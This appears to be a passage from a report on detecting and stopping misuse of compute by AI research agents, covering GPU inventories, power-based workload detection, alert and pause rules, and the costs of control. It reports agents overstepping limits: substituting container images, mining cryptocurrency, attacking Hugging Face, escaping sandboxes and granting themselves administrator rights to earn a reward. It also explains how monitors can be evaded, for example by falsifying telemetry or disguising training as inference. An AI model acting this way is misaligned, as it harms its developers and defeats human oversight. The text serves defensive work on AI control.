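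The agent successfully replaced the image in the mirror. If OpenAI's systems had then created or restarted a suitable target, they could have downloaded the agent's image and run it automatically. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents tried to trigger this by crashing their own targets so that a replacement would load. OpenAI found no evidence that any job downloaded or ran the false image.

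The substitution was dangerous because the agent changed the image's contents without changing its name. If the job had pinned the image by hash, the machine would have computed the hash of the file it received, found a mismatch and refused to start it. A signature check would also have rejected the file, because the agent's image wouldn't have had a valid signature from the trusted builder. Both checks happen on the machine that runs the image, so they work even when an agent fully controls the mirror.

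Signature checks and hash pinning give different results if an agent substitutes an older version of the real image with a known security flaw. The old version still has a valid signature, but its hash doesn't match the pinned one. Pinning therefore protects a single job better, while signatures are more convenient when images change often. Using both is sensible for large runs.

Neither check helps if the agent controls the machine that performs it, can edit the list of approved hashes, or got its malicious code into the image before the builder signed it. Both checks must therefore run outside any machine an agent might take over, including the host of its sandbox.

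Removing the mirror closed this route. In its plan of action, OpenAI also promises to isolate, restrict or replace other supporting services, but doesn't mention signed images or tamper-evident logs. Any replacement service that supplies images only by name could have the same weakness.

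## How can misuse of compute be detected and stopped?

Scheduler logs and provenance records miss programs that start directly on a GPU machine. These programs still occupy processors and draw power, and a company can measure both.

Compute misuse is the use of processors for work that nobody authorised, such as an unapproved training run, cryptocurrency mining or hidden inference (running a trained model to get answers from it). To detect it, a company has to compare what its processors did with what people approved.

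### Accounting for every GPU-hour

Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs, which gives it 240,000 GPU-hours a day. Each morning, software sorts the previous day's hours:

| Category | GPU-hours | Equivalent in GPUs running all day |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that match an approval | 228,000 | 9,500 |
| Idle | 9,000 | 375 |
| Unexplained | 3,000 | 125 |

To detect misuse of compute, monitoring software needs a list of every GPU the company owns or rents, the scheduler's log of which GPUs it assigned to each job, and the approval records for those jobs. It also needs a measurement, independent of the scheduler, of whether each GPU was busy.

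Most unexplained hours have innocent causes. A crashed job may leave a program running, or an engineer may test a repaired machine without booking it. If the daily total normally ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 unexplained hours, a day with 3,000 won't attract attention, and someone could hide a fair amount of work in it. The company can lower the normal total by giving repairs and tests their own category. It should also check when the unexplained hours occur and on which machines. A few minutes on each of several thousand machines is probably a bookkeeping problem, but the company should investigate if the same 125 GPUs run every night without explanation.

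In this example, the missing GPUs are only 1.25% of the cluster. At the speed assumed earlier for large training runs, they would need about 231 days to perform 10^24 operations, so they couldn't train a large model from scratch in a reasonable time. But they could run a lot of agents. If a server with eight GPUs can run a model for 50 agents at once, 15 such servers could support 750, slightly more than the number that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

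The idle hours need checking too, because GPUs that the scheduler hasn't assigned to anyone may still be in use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts under load and roughly a tenth of that when idle, so the 375 unassigned GPUs should draw about 26 kilowatts in total if they are idle. If the meters on their racks show 260 kilowatts, somebody is using them. The building's electricity meter is less useful, because an extra 234 kilowatts could go unnoticed in the ordinary variation of a site that uses several megawatts.

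### Telling training from inference

Power use, memory use and network traffic also partly indicate what a busy GPU is doing. Training repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The GPUs process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change, exchange the results and update the weights. Power use tends to rise and dip regularly as the GPUs alternate between calculation and exchange. Inference is more irregular because it depends on when requests arrive. The GPU processes each prompt in a burst of heavy calculation, then produces the answer one token at a time. This second phase is limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic speed.

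Training also takes more memory than inference. A common training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps the calculated changes and running averages of earlier changes as well as the weights. Inference can run with two bytes per parameter, plus some working memory for each conversation. For a model with 20 billion parameters, training therefore needs about 320 gigabytes, while inference needs 40 gigabytes plus the working memory.

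Network traffic can also indicate misuse. Machines that train a model together exchange large amounts of data in every cycle, whereas a model server mostly receives and sends text. Cryptocurrency mining involves almost no traffic between GPUs, but the miner usually has to report its results to a server outside the company.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests how well power measurements alone can identify what a chip is running. The researchers measured the current drawn by a single Nvidia H200 GPU with an external probe, taking 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even though the tested models were not in its training data.

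They then tried to fool the detector by disguising training as inference in four ways, which produced another 680 recordings. For each disguise, they trained the detector on the other three and tested it on the one left out. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises and did worse on the fourth.

Readings from an external probe are harder to falsify than those from the GPU's own sensors. Companies usually read those sensors through NVML, Nvidia's monitoring interface, but anyone who controls the machine can falsify NVML readings or replay old ones. An agent that has taken over its execution machine can do the same, so at least one measurement should come from equipment the agent can't reach, such as a rack's power supply.

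Collecting the GPU's own readings across a whole cluster, however, adds much less overhead. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trains a classifier on more than 100 hours of these readings from 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads that don't involve machine learning. The paper contrasts this approach with WAVE, which identifies inference with 87–93% accuracy from detailed performance counters but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. An hour of work would take 13–54 hours, which makes WAVE impractical for continuous monitoring.

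*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers the harder case in which neither the machine nor the GPU can be trusted. Its method runs measurements on the GPU and looks for delays that suggest other work is competing for the processor or memory. These delays can reveal that a supposedly idle GPU is busy, but they are weaker evidence of what it is doing. The paper presents the method as a complement to other forms of accountability.

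All three papers are mainly about governance, where a regulator may need to check an operator who doesn't want to cooperate. A company watching its own agents has an easier task because it already knows what each GPU is supposed to be doing and only has to check whether the activity matches. If a job registered as inference shows the steady rhythm and high memory use of training, someone should look at it.

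This comparison is less useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model uses inference to attempt tasks and then trains on the results. An approved reinforcement learning job therefore produces both patterns, and a small amount of extra inference or training would be hard to notice.

### Misuse inside an approved job

An agent can misuse its approved GPUs as well as unregistered ones. Suppose the agent in the fine-tuning example gets its eight GPUs for six hours but spends a quarter of that time training a different model. The inventory would still show 48 approved GPU-hours and the power readings would still show training, so neither would reveal the misuse.

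The missing work may show up as slow progress. At 4×10^14 operations per second, 48 GPU-hours provide about 6.9×10^19 operations. Training the one-billion-parameter model takes about 6×10^9 operations per token, so the job should get through

6.9×10^19 ÷ (6×10^9) = 11.5 billion tokens.

If the job gets through only 8.6 billion, a quarter of the compute is unaccounted for. Slow storage or inefficient code may be the cause, rather than misuse. Comparing the job with earlier ones of the same kind helps to tell the difference, but it will still flag some jobs that are only inefficient and miss some misuse.

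The agent could also report a false token count. To check it, the company can take two consecutive checkpoints, rerun the training between them with the approved code and data, and see whether the result nearly matches the second checkpoint. It may not match exactly because GPU calculations can vary slightly from run to run. Checking a randomly chosen 1% of a run uses about 1% of the run's compute, and the agent can't prepare for the check if it doesn't know which part the company will choose.

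Alibaba's research team found misuse of this kind through firewall alerts. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical paper on Alibaba's ROME model, reports that while the team was training the model to act as an agent, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

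The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs at irregular times. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed the agent starting the actions that caused the traffic. In one case the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. It had also diverted some GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining. The agent hadn't been told to do either, and its tasks didn't require it.

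The first warning of the mining came from network traffic, not from the training curves, which show how well a model is learning. The team then used records from separate systems to connect the traffic to particular actions by the agent. This required reliable timestamps in both sets of records. An inventory of GPU-hours would probably have missed the mining, because the GPUs belonged to an approved job.

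The paper attributes the behaviour to side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning. The evidence that the agent started the mining is fairly direct, but this explanation is more speculative. The paper doesn't discuss whether instructions hidden in the code or data the agent handled could have prompted the mining, and it gives no figure for the GPU time lost. The team later built training examples in which the agent had to safely complete ordinary tasks that contained security traps. These may make the behaviour less common, but a company would still want the firewall.

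### Why rare misuse produces many false alarms

A detector that is right 97% of the time may still be useless on a large cluster, because nearly all jobs are harmless. Suppose a company runs 100,000 jobs and 10 of them involve misuse. A detector catches 95% of the bad jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. It raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If staff spend half an hour on each alarm, they will need about 505 hours to find nine or ten bad jobs. The table shows what happens when the detector wrongly flags fewer good jobs but still catches 95% of the bad ones.

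| Good jobs wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 505 hours |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% | 55 hours |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 10 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half the alarms are real, so staff have good reason to take each one seriously. At 1%, they would probably learn to dismiss them. Keeping the false-alarm rate low therefore matters much more here than catching the last few bad jobs, because raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would find only half a bad job more on average.

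It is also hard to show that a detector is this accurate. Even if it raised no false alarms on 930 harmless recordings, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a company would need to test about 30,000 harmless jobs with no false alarms. The power experiment on the H200 is far too small for that. A large developer can collect the data fairly quickly from its own cluster if it is willing to run the detector for a while before relying on it.

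Longer jobs also produce more false alarms if a detector checks each short window separately. A six-hour job contains 4,320 five-second windows, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows will flag a harmless job about 43 times. The detector should raise an alarm only if the suspicious pattern persists. This removes brief, random errors, but not those caused by a harmless but unusual job, which may look suspicious in every window.

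A second check helps more. Suppose each of the roughly 1,010 jobs flagged at the 1% rate goes to a slower, more expensive test that clears 99% of the harmless ones and still flags 95% of the bad ones. About 10 false alarms and nine true ones would remain. This works only if the second test uses different evidence from the first. If both rely on power readings, a harmless job with strange power use may fail both. Checking the approval record, the network traffic or the job's code is more likely to expose the mistake.

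OpenAI's monitoring of its agents has several stages of this kind. In the first, classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI hasn't published the false-alarm rate of each stage, so outsiders can't do the calculation above for its system. Part of the system depends on interpreting what a model is doing, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make this possible are weakening.

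### How METR missed $600,000 of stolen usage

Misuse can also be hard to see because heavy use is normal. In March 2026, somebody stole an API key from METR and used it for three weeks to run publicly available AI models. METR (2026) disclosed in August that this used up about $600,000 worth of credits, which the models' developer had given it for free.

The key was on a researcher's personal cloud server, which ran a dashboard for managing agents. The researcher had put the dashboard behind a login page, but a flaw in the AI-written software silently disabled the login. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the thief had reached anything more sensitive.

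METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed the usage. Its staff often run very large evaluations and were used to seeing odd errors about usage limits, many of them spurious. The internal usage dashboard didn't show every user the requests that had hit those limits. Because METR wasn't paying, no bill arrived and no budget ran out. That kind of key also didn't support spending limits at the time.

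A similar theft happened in February, when thieves used a small Mexican company's stolen key for Google's Gemini models. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that the company normally spent about $180 a month and was billed more than $82,000 after roughly two days. The thieves spent about $41,000 a day, which is not much more than in METR's case but is an enormous jump from the company's usual $6. A hard limit of $500 would have stopped them in less than 20 minutes, but a limit that low would make METR's normal work impossible.

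An organisation with large and irregular usage needs to match its usage to specific work, as in the GPU inventory. If each evaluation has its own key and budget, the organisation can compare the tokens used on that key with the evaluation's own token count. A key that is active when no evaluation is running is suspicious even if it uses very little. METR's shared key for public models made this comparison difficult, because large evaluations and stolen usage went through the same account.

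Since the theft, METR has added spending alerts where it can and started to monitor for unusual use of keys. It has also made its credentials expire sooner and worked to remove uninformative alerts. Removing those alerts may matter as much as the other changes, because a new alert achieves little if staff already ignore the ones they get.

### Agents running without permission

Unauthorised internal deployment is the most worrying form of hidden inference. METR defines such a "rogue deployment" as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started one. Each company gave METR information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning.

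METR organised the evidence by means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the companies' safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They did not have the means to keep it running despite serious efforts to find and remove it.

The finding about means fits METR's other observations of the agents' engineering ability. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. Setting up a harness and getting a model to answer through it is probably that kind of project, because the agent can easily test whether it works. But an agent can't safely test whether it can stay hidden from a monitor, because getting caught may end the deployment.

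METR was judging what could plausibly happen, and its conclusion doesn't mean that it found a rogue deployment at any of the four companies. But the assessment covers only four weeks in February and March, and METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months. It tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The report is less helpful for comparing how well each company tracks its processors. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, and the companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. OpenAI has since disclosed that before August its monitoring did not cover all training and inference that involved tools.

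The way to detect a rogue deployment depends on where the model runs. If its agents use the company's own model server, their requests will look much like everyone else's, so the server should accept requests only from a workload identity linked to a current task. An agent could still send extra requests under its own identity, so each task also needs a token budget.

If the agents run their own copy of a model, they need the weights and some GPUs. The checkpoint store should have a record of someone reading the weights, and the inventory should show GPUs that are busy without a matching job. Either record alone might have an innocent explanation, but it is much harder to explain a machine that read a large model's weights and has drawn unexplained power ever since.

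Checking compute use against the inventory can find agents that shouldn't be running, but not approved agents that are doing the wrong thing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside evaluation jobs that staff had started, so every GPU-hour would have matched an approval. Finding such misuse requires monitoring agents' actions and network traffic.

### From an alert to a pause

Before an alert arrives, a company has to decide who receives it, who may act on it and what happens if nobody is sure. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a real alert and let the run continue. The company's August rules make a repeat less likely by changing the default.

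OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the pause rule applies, so they no longer need to prove that something is wrong to stop a run.

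If both deadlines are met, the pause comes about an hour after the system first detects the activity, which may have started much earlier. An hour is acceptable for most compute misuse, since the 125 unexplained GPUs would waste only another 125 GPU-hours. It is too long for theft of a model, which could take 13 minutes over a fast connection, so bandwidth limits and automatic blocks have to guard against it.

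Pausing a job by mistake usually does little harm by comparison. If a run on 1,000 GPUs stops for an hour, it loses 1,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.14% of a 29-day run, plus any work done since its last checkpoint. Ten such pauses would lose about 1.4%. But the rule becomes unworkable if false alarms are common. Three teams can't investigate 1,000 alarms in half an hour each, so they would either pause harmless jobs all day or ignore the rule. OpenAI avoids some of this problem by applying the rule only to its most serious alerts.

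Paging all three teams makes sense because the researchers who own a run can often explain strange behaviour quickly, for example if they have just started a larger test. But they also want the run to finish, so someone outside their team should check the explanation against the approval record or the job's code. OpenAI's post doesn't say who decides if the teams disagree. Read literally, the rule settles most disagreements, because teams that disagree haven't conclusively shown that the alarm is false.

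Less serious signals don't justify waking three teams. A company might divide them up as follows, with the last row based on OpenAI's rule:

| Signal | First action | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| A small, new gap in the GPU inventory | Open an inquiry for the next working day | The team that runs the cluster |
| A job reaches its compute budget | The scheduler stops it automatically | The job's owner, who can request more |
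| A key is active when its task isn't running | The token service suspends the key | The security team |
| A GPU holds a major model's weights without a matching job | Cut the machine's network access and pause its work | The security and safety teams |
| A likely breach of a critical security boundary | Pause unless staff show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | The safety, security and research teams |

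The automatic actions are for cases where the rule is clear and a mistake is easy to correct. Wrongly suspending a key may interrupt an experiment, but its owner will notice and ask for it to be restored.

### Making the stop work

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for tracking and stopping model workloads, which OpenAI built after its automatic shutdown failed in September. Every research inference workload connects to it, including inference for reinforcement learning, evaluations and data processing. This system carried out the 35-second halt.

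OpenAI designed Control Room to keep working when other systems fail. If Control Room itself goes down, model output stops, which engineers call failing closed. One way to build this is to give each model server a permission that expires after, say, 20 seconds unless a central system renews it. To stop a job, the central system stops renewing permissions for the servers running it. If the central system crashes or loses its connection, the permissions expire and the servers stop as well. But this means a fault in one system can interrupt research across the whole company, so people will be tempted to weaken the safeguard after the first few outages.

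The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop. On July 19, the first attempts to stop the runs came more than five and a half hours after the alert, and a faster shutoff switch would have saved almost none of that time. In September, it would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours that the model stayed online, because monitoring had already detected it. Control Room therefore depends on the deadlines for alerts and decisions. A company should test the whole sequence regularly, including whether on-call staff answer at three in the morning.

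Halting a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop jobs the model has already started. The agent can't send new commands, but a training job or mining program it launched earlier may still be running. A system that stops registered inference workloads can't stop unregistered ones. The company needs the GPU inventory to find these jobs and workloads, and a way to shut down the machines directly.

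### Cancelling the agent's credentials

After the pause, the company has to make sure that nobody can use the agent's access. A sensible order is:

1. Halt the model's output, so the agent can't react to what follows.
2. Block the sandbox's network traffic, and stop any jobs and sub-agents that the agent started.
3. Save a copy of the machine's memory and disk for investigators.
4. Tell the token service to refuse new tokens for this agent's identity, and cancel those still in use.
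5. Replace every long-lived key that the machine could read, including keys that don't seem to have been used.
6. Search the logs for accounts, keys or files that the agent created elsewhere, and remove them.

Short-lived tokens and separate identities make the fourth step quick, because staff can cut off one agent without interrupting the others.

Investigators often don't know at first how much an intruder has reached, so it is safer to revoke too much access and restore some later. After METR found the source of its stolen key, it revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped and copied the server, and replaced every credential stored there. It also copied and wiped the researcher's laptop and told the AI company whose models the thief had used. An outside security firm, Calif, then checked METR's conclusions and looked for other signs of a break-in.

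Before the job restarts, someone should check that every account and key it can reach belongs to a person or task the company recognises. This final search is easy to neglect, but stopping OpenAI's agents last summer would not have removed the accounts they had created or the signing key they had left in the package mirror.

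## What do these controls cost, and do they do enough?

OpenAI's posts since August give the fullest public account of what controls on research agents cost, because the company had to rebuild much of its research environment while people were still working in it. OpenAI wrote that the work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It has published some of the individual costs, but no total.

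### The published costs

The clearest figure is for monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors, though this varies substantially between workloads. If 3,000 GPUs in a cluster of 10,000 run monitored agents, monitoring needs about 600 more, or 6% of the cluster. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the overhead at a fifth of a whole computing cluster, which is too high. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference and the monitors themselves, the monitors would use a sixth of it (20 ÷ 120). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't work out what share monitoring actually uses. OpenAI won't charge customers for monitoring.

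Monitoring costs continue as long as agents run, and they grow with use. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of agent time a day at list prices, according to OpenAI. If monitoring added 20% to that, it would cost more than $120 a day for that researcher.

| Cost | What OpenAI has published | How often it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Roughly 20% of the inference compute monitored | Continuously |
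| Moving workloads to stronger environments | "Great cost and delays", without a figure | Mostly once |
| First pause, announced August 18 | Two weeks without reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Once |
| Second pause, September 20 to October 1 | 11 days, and the loss of one training run | Once |
| Safety documentation | No figure | Before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run |
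| Security testing | No figure | Continuously |

The second pause was broader than the first. It covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot. OpenAI also abandoned the run in which a model had reached the internet, and planned to start again with better alignment training. By October 23 it had resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

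A pause delays work only once if the company doesn't need another. The two pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days from July 20 to October 1, or about a third, though they covered somewhat different work. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold for longer than the first pause lasted.

In the week after OpenAI restricted its Astra model on August 7, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analysed. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that total allocation fell by about 2%. For every 100 GPUs originally allocated to Astra-class models, about 59 were freed, and about 50 of those went to other models. If 50 GPUs is a 17.2% increase, the other models had about 293 to begin with, so the total fell by about 9 GPUs from 393.

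Little compute went to waste that week, but time on an older model may be less useful to researchers than time on the newest one. Reinforcement learning had dropped sharply after the July 20 shutdown, while teams rebuilt their workflows. Restricting one model can also move work to models with lighter safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work.

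### The cost of approval

Suppose a company's agents make 400 requests a day, and two people spend six minutes each on every request. Reviewing them all takes

400 × 2 × 6 = 4,800 minutes, or 80 person-hours,

which is full-time work for ten people. If they review only the largest 2% of requests, measured by compute, they have eight to read and need 1.6 person-hours.

The cheaper rule leaves 392 requests a day without human review. Suppose the eight largest jobs use three quarters of the 240,000 GPU-hours that a 10,000-GPU cluster provides each day. The other 392 jobs then average about 153 GPU-hours each, more than three times what the fine-tuning run needed. That would run an eight-GPU server for 19 hours. At the rate assumed earlier, such a server could support 50 unauthorised agents.

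A rule based on size also misses requests that use almost no compute. Copying a model's weights, exempting a run from monitoring and adding a destination to the network allowlist would all fall into the unreviewed 98%.

A better rule also sends these dangerous requests to both approvers, whatever their size. If there are 12 a day, this adds 2.4 person-hours. One person could then check a random 5% of the remaining 380 requests, or 19 requests, in another 1.9 hours. The total is 5.9 person-hours, about 7% of the time needed to review everything. The random check has only a 5% chance of including any particular bad request, but someone who makes 20 has a 64% chance of having at least one checked.

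Six minutes is too short to review a run that will occupy a thousand GPUs for weeks. If each approver spends an hour on each of the eight largest requests, the total rises to about 20 person-hours, which is still only a quarter of 80.

Reading 39 requests carefully may also protect a company better than skimming 400. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people who ignore confirmation requests or passively click through them can create an "illusion of oversight". It considers it impractical to review every output when many agents work in parallel.

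### Less visible costs

Under network restrictions, a single wait for a new package or paper hardly matters. But a project that depends on unfamiliar software may need a dozen packages, and the agent may find out about each one only after getting the one before it, so the waits add up.

Blocking access can also make agents behave worse. In its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that models in training were especially likely to probe their environment when they lacked tools or internet access they expected. One task required an agent to set the time shown on a post on a locally hosted social media site, but the site's interface didn't allow this. The agent explored its environment until it found a way to give itself administrator rights, then changed the time and earned a reward. A company that cuts off the internet therefore also has to repair or remove the tasks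 that depend on it. OpenAI says it tries to fix such tasks but has difficulty catching every one in such large training runs.

These controls also slow safety research. A pause that covers evaluations delays the tests that would show whether a model is dangerous. Researchers who study misbehaviour also often need the newest models, which have the tightest restrictions.

OpenAI tried to limit this delay by choosing the order in which it restarted work. After the July shutdown, it fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could safely resume. OpenAI says it prioritized safety and alignment work when moving workloads to the new environments. Between July 20 and August 6, most of the GPU time for Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to testing the security improvements.

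This order makes sense because other research is riskier when the safety work is behind. But OpenAI hasn't explained how it decides what counts as safety work. A team facing weeks in the queue has a reason to call its project safety work, so someone outside the team should decide.

Monitoring agents also means **monitoring staff**, because an agent's transcript includes the researcher's instructions, unfinished ideas and complaints. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring agents without compromising users' privacy as an open problem. The loss of privacy could also harm safety, because employees who expect a system to read everything they type may be slower to criticise a project. A company could automate routine monitoring and let people open a transcript only after an alert or with a recorded reason.

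The approved route has to be fast enough that people use it. Frustrated researchers may otherwise look for workarounds, such as moving a blocked task to a personal cloud account or sharing a colleague's broader permissions. The work then leaves the monitored environment, which may be worse than having no rule. METR's stolen key was on a researcher's personal server, although there is no evidence that frustration with controls was the reason.

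Finally, approval rules give approvers more power. Someone who can refuse large runs can favour their own team's projects or delay a rival's. Approvers under commercial pressure may also approve a run their staff consider unsafe. Requiring written reasons would make such decisions easier to challenge, and a company could rotate some approvers.

### Do strict limits help less careful rivals?

Critics of strict controls can argue that safety depends on who leads the field. A company that uses compute for monitoring and waits for approvals gets less research done with the same processors. If a less careful rival builds the most capable model first, the world faces the same dangers with fewer precautions. The careful company also loses some influence over what others do, and revenue that could have funded safety research. Defence may suffer too, because OpenAI expects models to do most security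 work soon, including defending against other models.

Monitors take up GPUs that could otherwise serve customers or train models, and compute is scarce enough for this to matter. In September, OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

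Rivals may not slow down at the same time. The Next Web reports that days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presents the pause as a move in a contest between the two companies and notes that neither was stopping.

At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers, but Siddiqui expects agreement to be difficult. A joint slowdown also carries legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for the Anthropic chief executive's call to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

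This is a serious argument against a long pause by one company, but a much weaker one against the basic controls, because OpenAI lost time largely by not having them. A read-only credential for the package mirror would have required almost no resources and would have prevented the first message board. If monitoring takes 6% of a cluster, as in the example above, a year of monitoring uses as much compute as the whole cluster provides in 22 days. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days. The comparison is rough, since researchers found other uses for some of the paused GPUs, but it suggests that prevention can use less compute than an interruption wastes.

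Controls also protect a company's lead. If a rival steals the company's model weights, the rival catches up at once, no matter how much the company saved by skipping network restrictions.

So far, OpenAI seems to have remained among the leading AI developers despite the pauses. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, which was 16 days after it announced the first pause. The full effect may not be visible yet, because Altman said the pause would affect later releases.

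Shared rules would remove much of the competitive disadvantage. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to The Next Web, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, and he wants those standards to become mandatory. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that a delay should last as long as a developer needs to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed period. A company that already has good controls would then lose less time than one that has to build them.

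### Can known controls hold agents that find new flaws?

Other critics think the minimum is far too weak. Credentials, firewalls and logs all depend on software, and capable agents can find unknown flaws in it. The controls have to stop every attempt, but thousands of agents can keep trying, and one that succeeds can tell the others how. A list of established security practices may therefore protect a company badly against next year's models, even if it works well against last year's.

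OpenAI concludes in its technical report that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and says that models may attack the control systems themselves. It recommends several independent controls for each purpose.

Suppose 1,000 agents try to leave their sandboxes, and each layer of security stops 90% of the agents that reach it. If the layers fail independently, 10 agents get through two layers and one gets through three. If monitoring then stops 95% of the escaped agents before they do harm, one attempt in 2,000 ends in harm with two layers, compared with one in 100 without monitoring. These figures are optimistic, because an agent skilled enough to break one layer is more likely to break the next.

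Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that controls like these will hold. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that the strongest unreleased models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. One researcher expects models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many of the current safeguards.

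The sources are anonymous and the article doesn't describe the tests, so readers can't tell which controls failed or whether the models had received help that an ordinary agent wouldn't get. But the claim fits what OpenAI published in October about its own test agents, which had escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new paths to the internet. Employees of two competing companies also have little obvious reason to exaggerate the same weakness.

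OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides. It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

The companies' staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but research agents would still run on those models, close to the weights and the code for the next generation. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If future models were kept internal, the basic controls would matter more than they do now.

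The minimum also leaves out some kinds of misuse unrelated to escape. Clymer and colleagues count research on weapons of mass destruction, as well as unauthorised training runs, as egregious compute misuse. A GPU inventory can't detect weapons research inside an approved job.

This second criticism is persuasive for the most capable models, but the basic controls are still useful. Some of them remove access altogether, so they depend less on flawless software. An agent can't steal a credential that its machine never held, and an agent that never receives a model's weights has to break into another system to get them. The controls also help against less capable agents, ordinary mistakes and dishonest employees. For the strongest models, a company needs evidence that the controls hold against that particular model before giving it tools. If it can't get that evidence, it should hold the model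 back, which is a decision about training and use rather than a security control.

### Tighter limits or better-behaved models?

If containment can't be perfect, it helps to have agents that rarely try to get out. The main evidence is preliminary. OpenAI found that a commercial product's harness and system prompt (its standing instructions) can cut attacks on outside infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold, compared with the lighter, generic instructions that research evaluations normally use. OpenAI's report identifies the harness as ChatGPT's in one place and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

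The result is impressive for a change that took so little effort. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software around the model, so the test doesn't directly measure the effect of better training. Training still matters indirectly, because a model must first learn to follow such instructions. The test also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker planted contrary instructions in the material the agent reads.

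To see how this compares with access limits, suppose that without the better instructions an agent attacks outside infrastructure in 10% of runs. OpenAI's report doesn't give the real rate. In 100,000 runs there would be 10,000 attempts, and a 100-fold reduction would leave 100. If access limits stop 99% of attempts, the number that succeed is:

| | No access limits | Limits that stop 99% |
|---|---|---|
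| Generic instructions | 10,000 | 100 |
| Commercial harness and instructions | 100 | 1 |

In this example the two measures are equally effective, and using both is far better than using either alone. But the bottom right figure may be too low, because the few agents that still attack despite clear instructions could be the most persistent, and access limits might stop fewer of them.

OpenAI's commercial products also offer an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks actions requiring special permissions before they happen. In preliminary tests on records from the break-in, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. The longer OpenAI's models could reason about a task, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and join the message board, so limiting the number of tokens an agent can use might reduce this behavior as well as costs.

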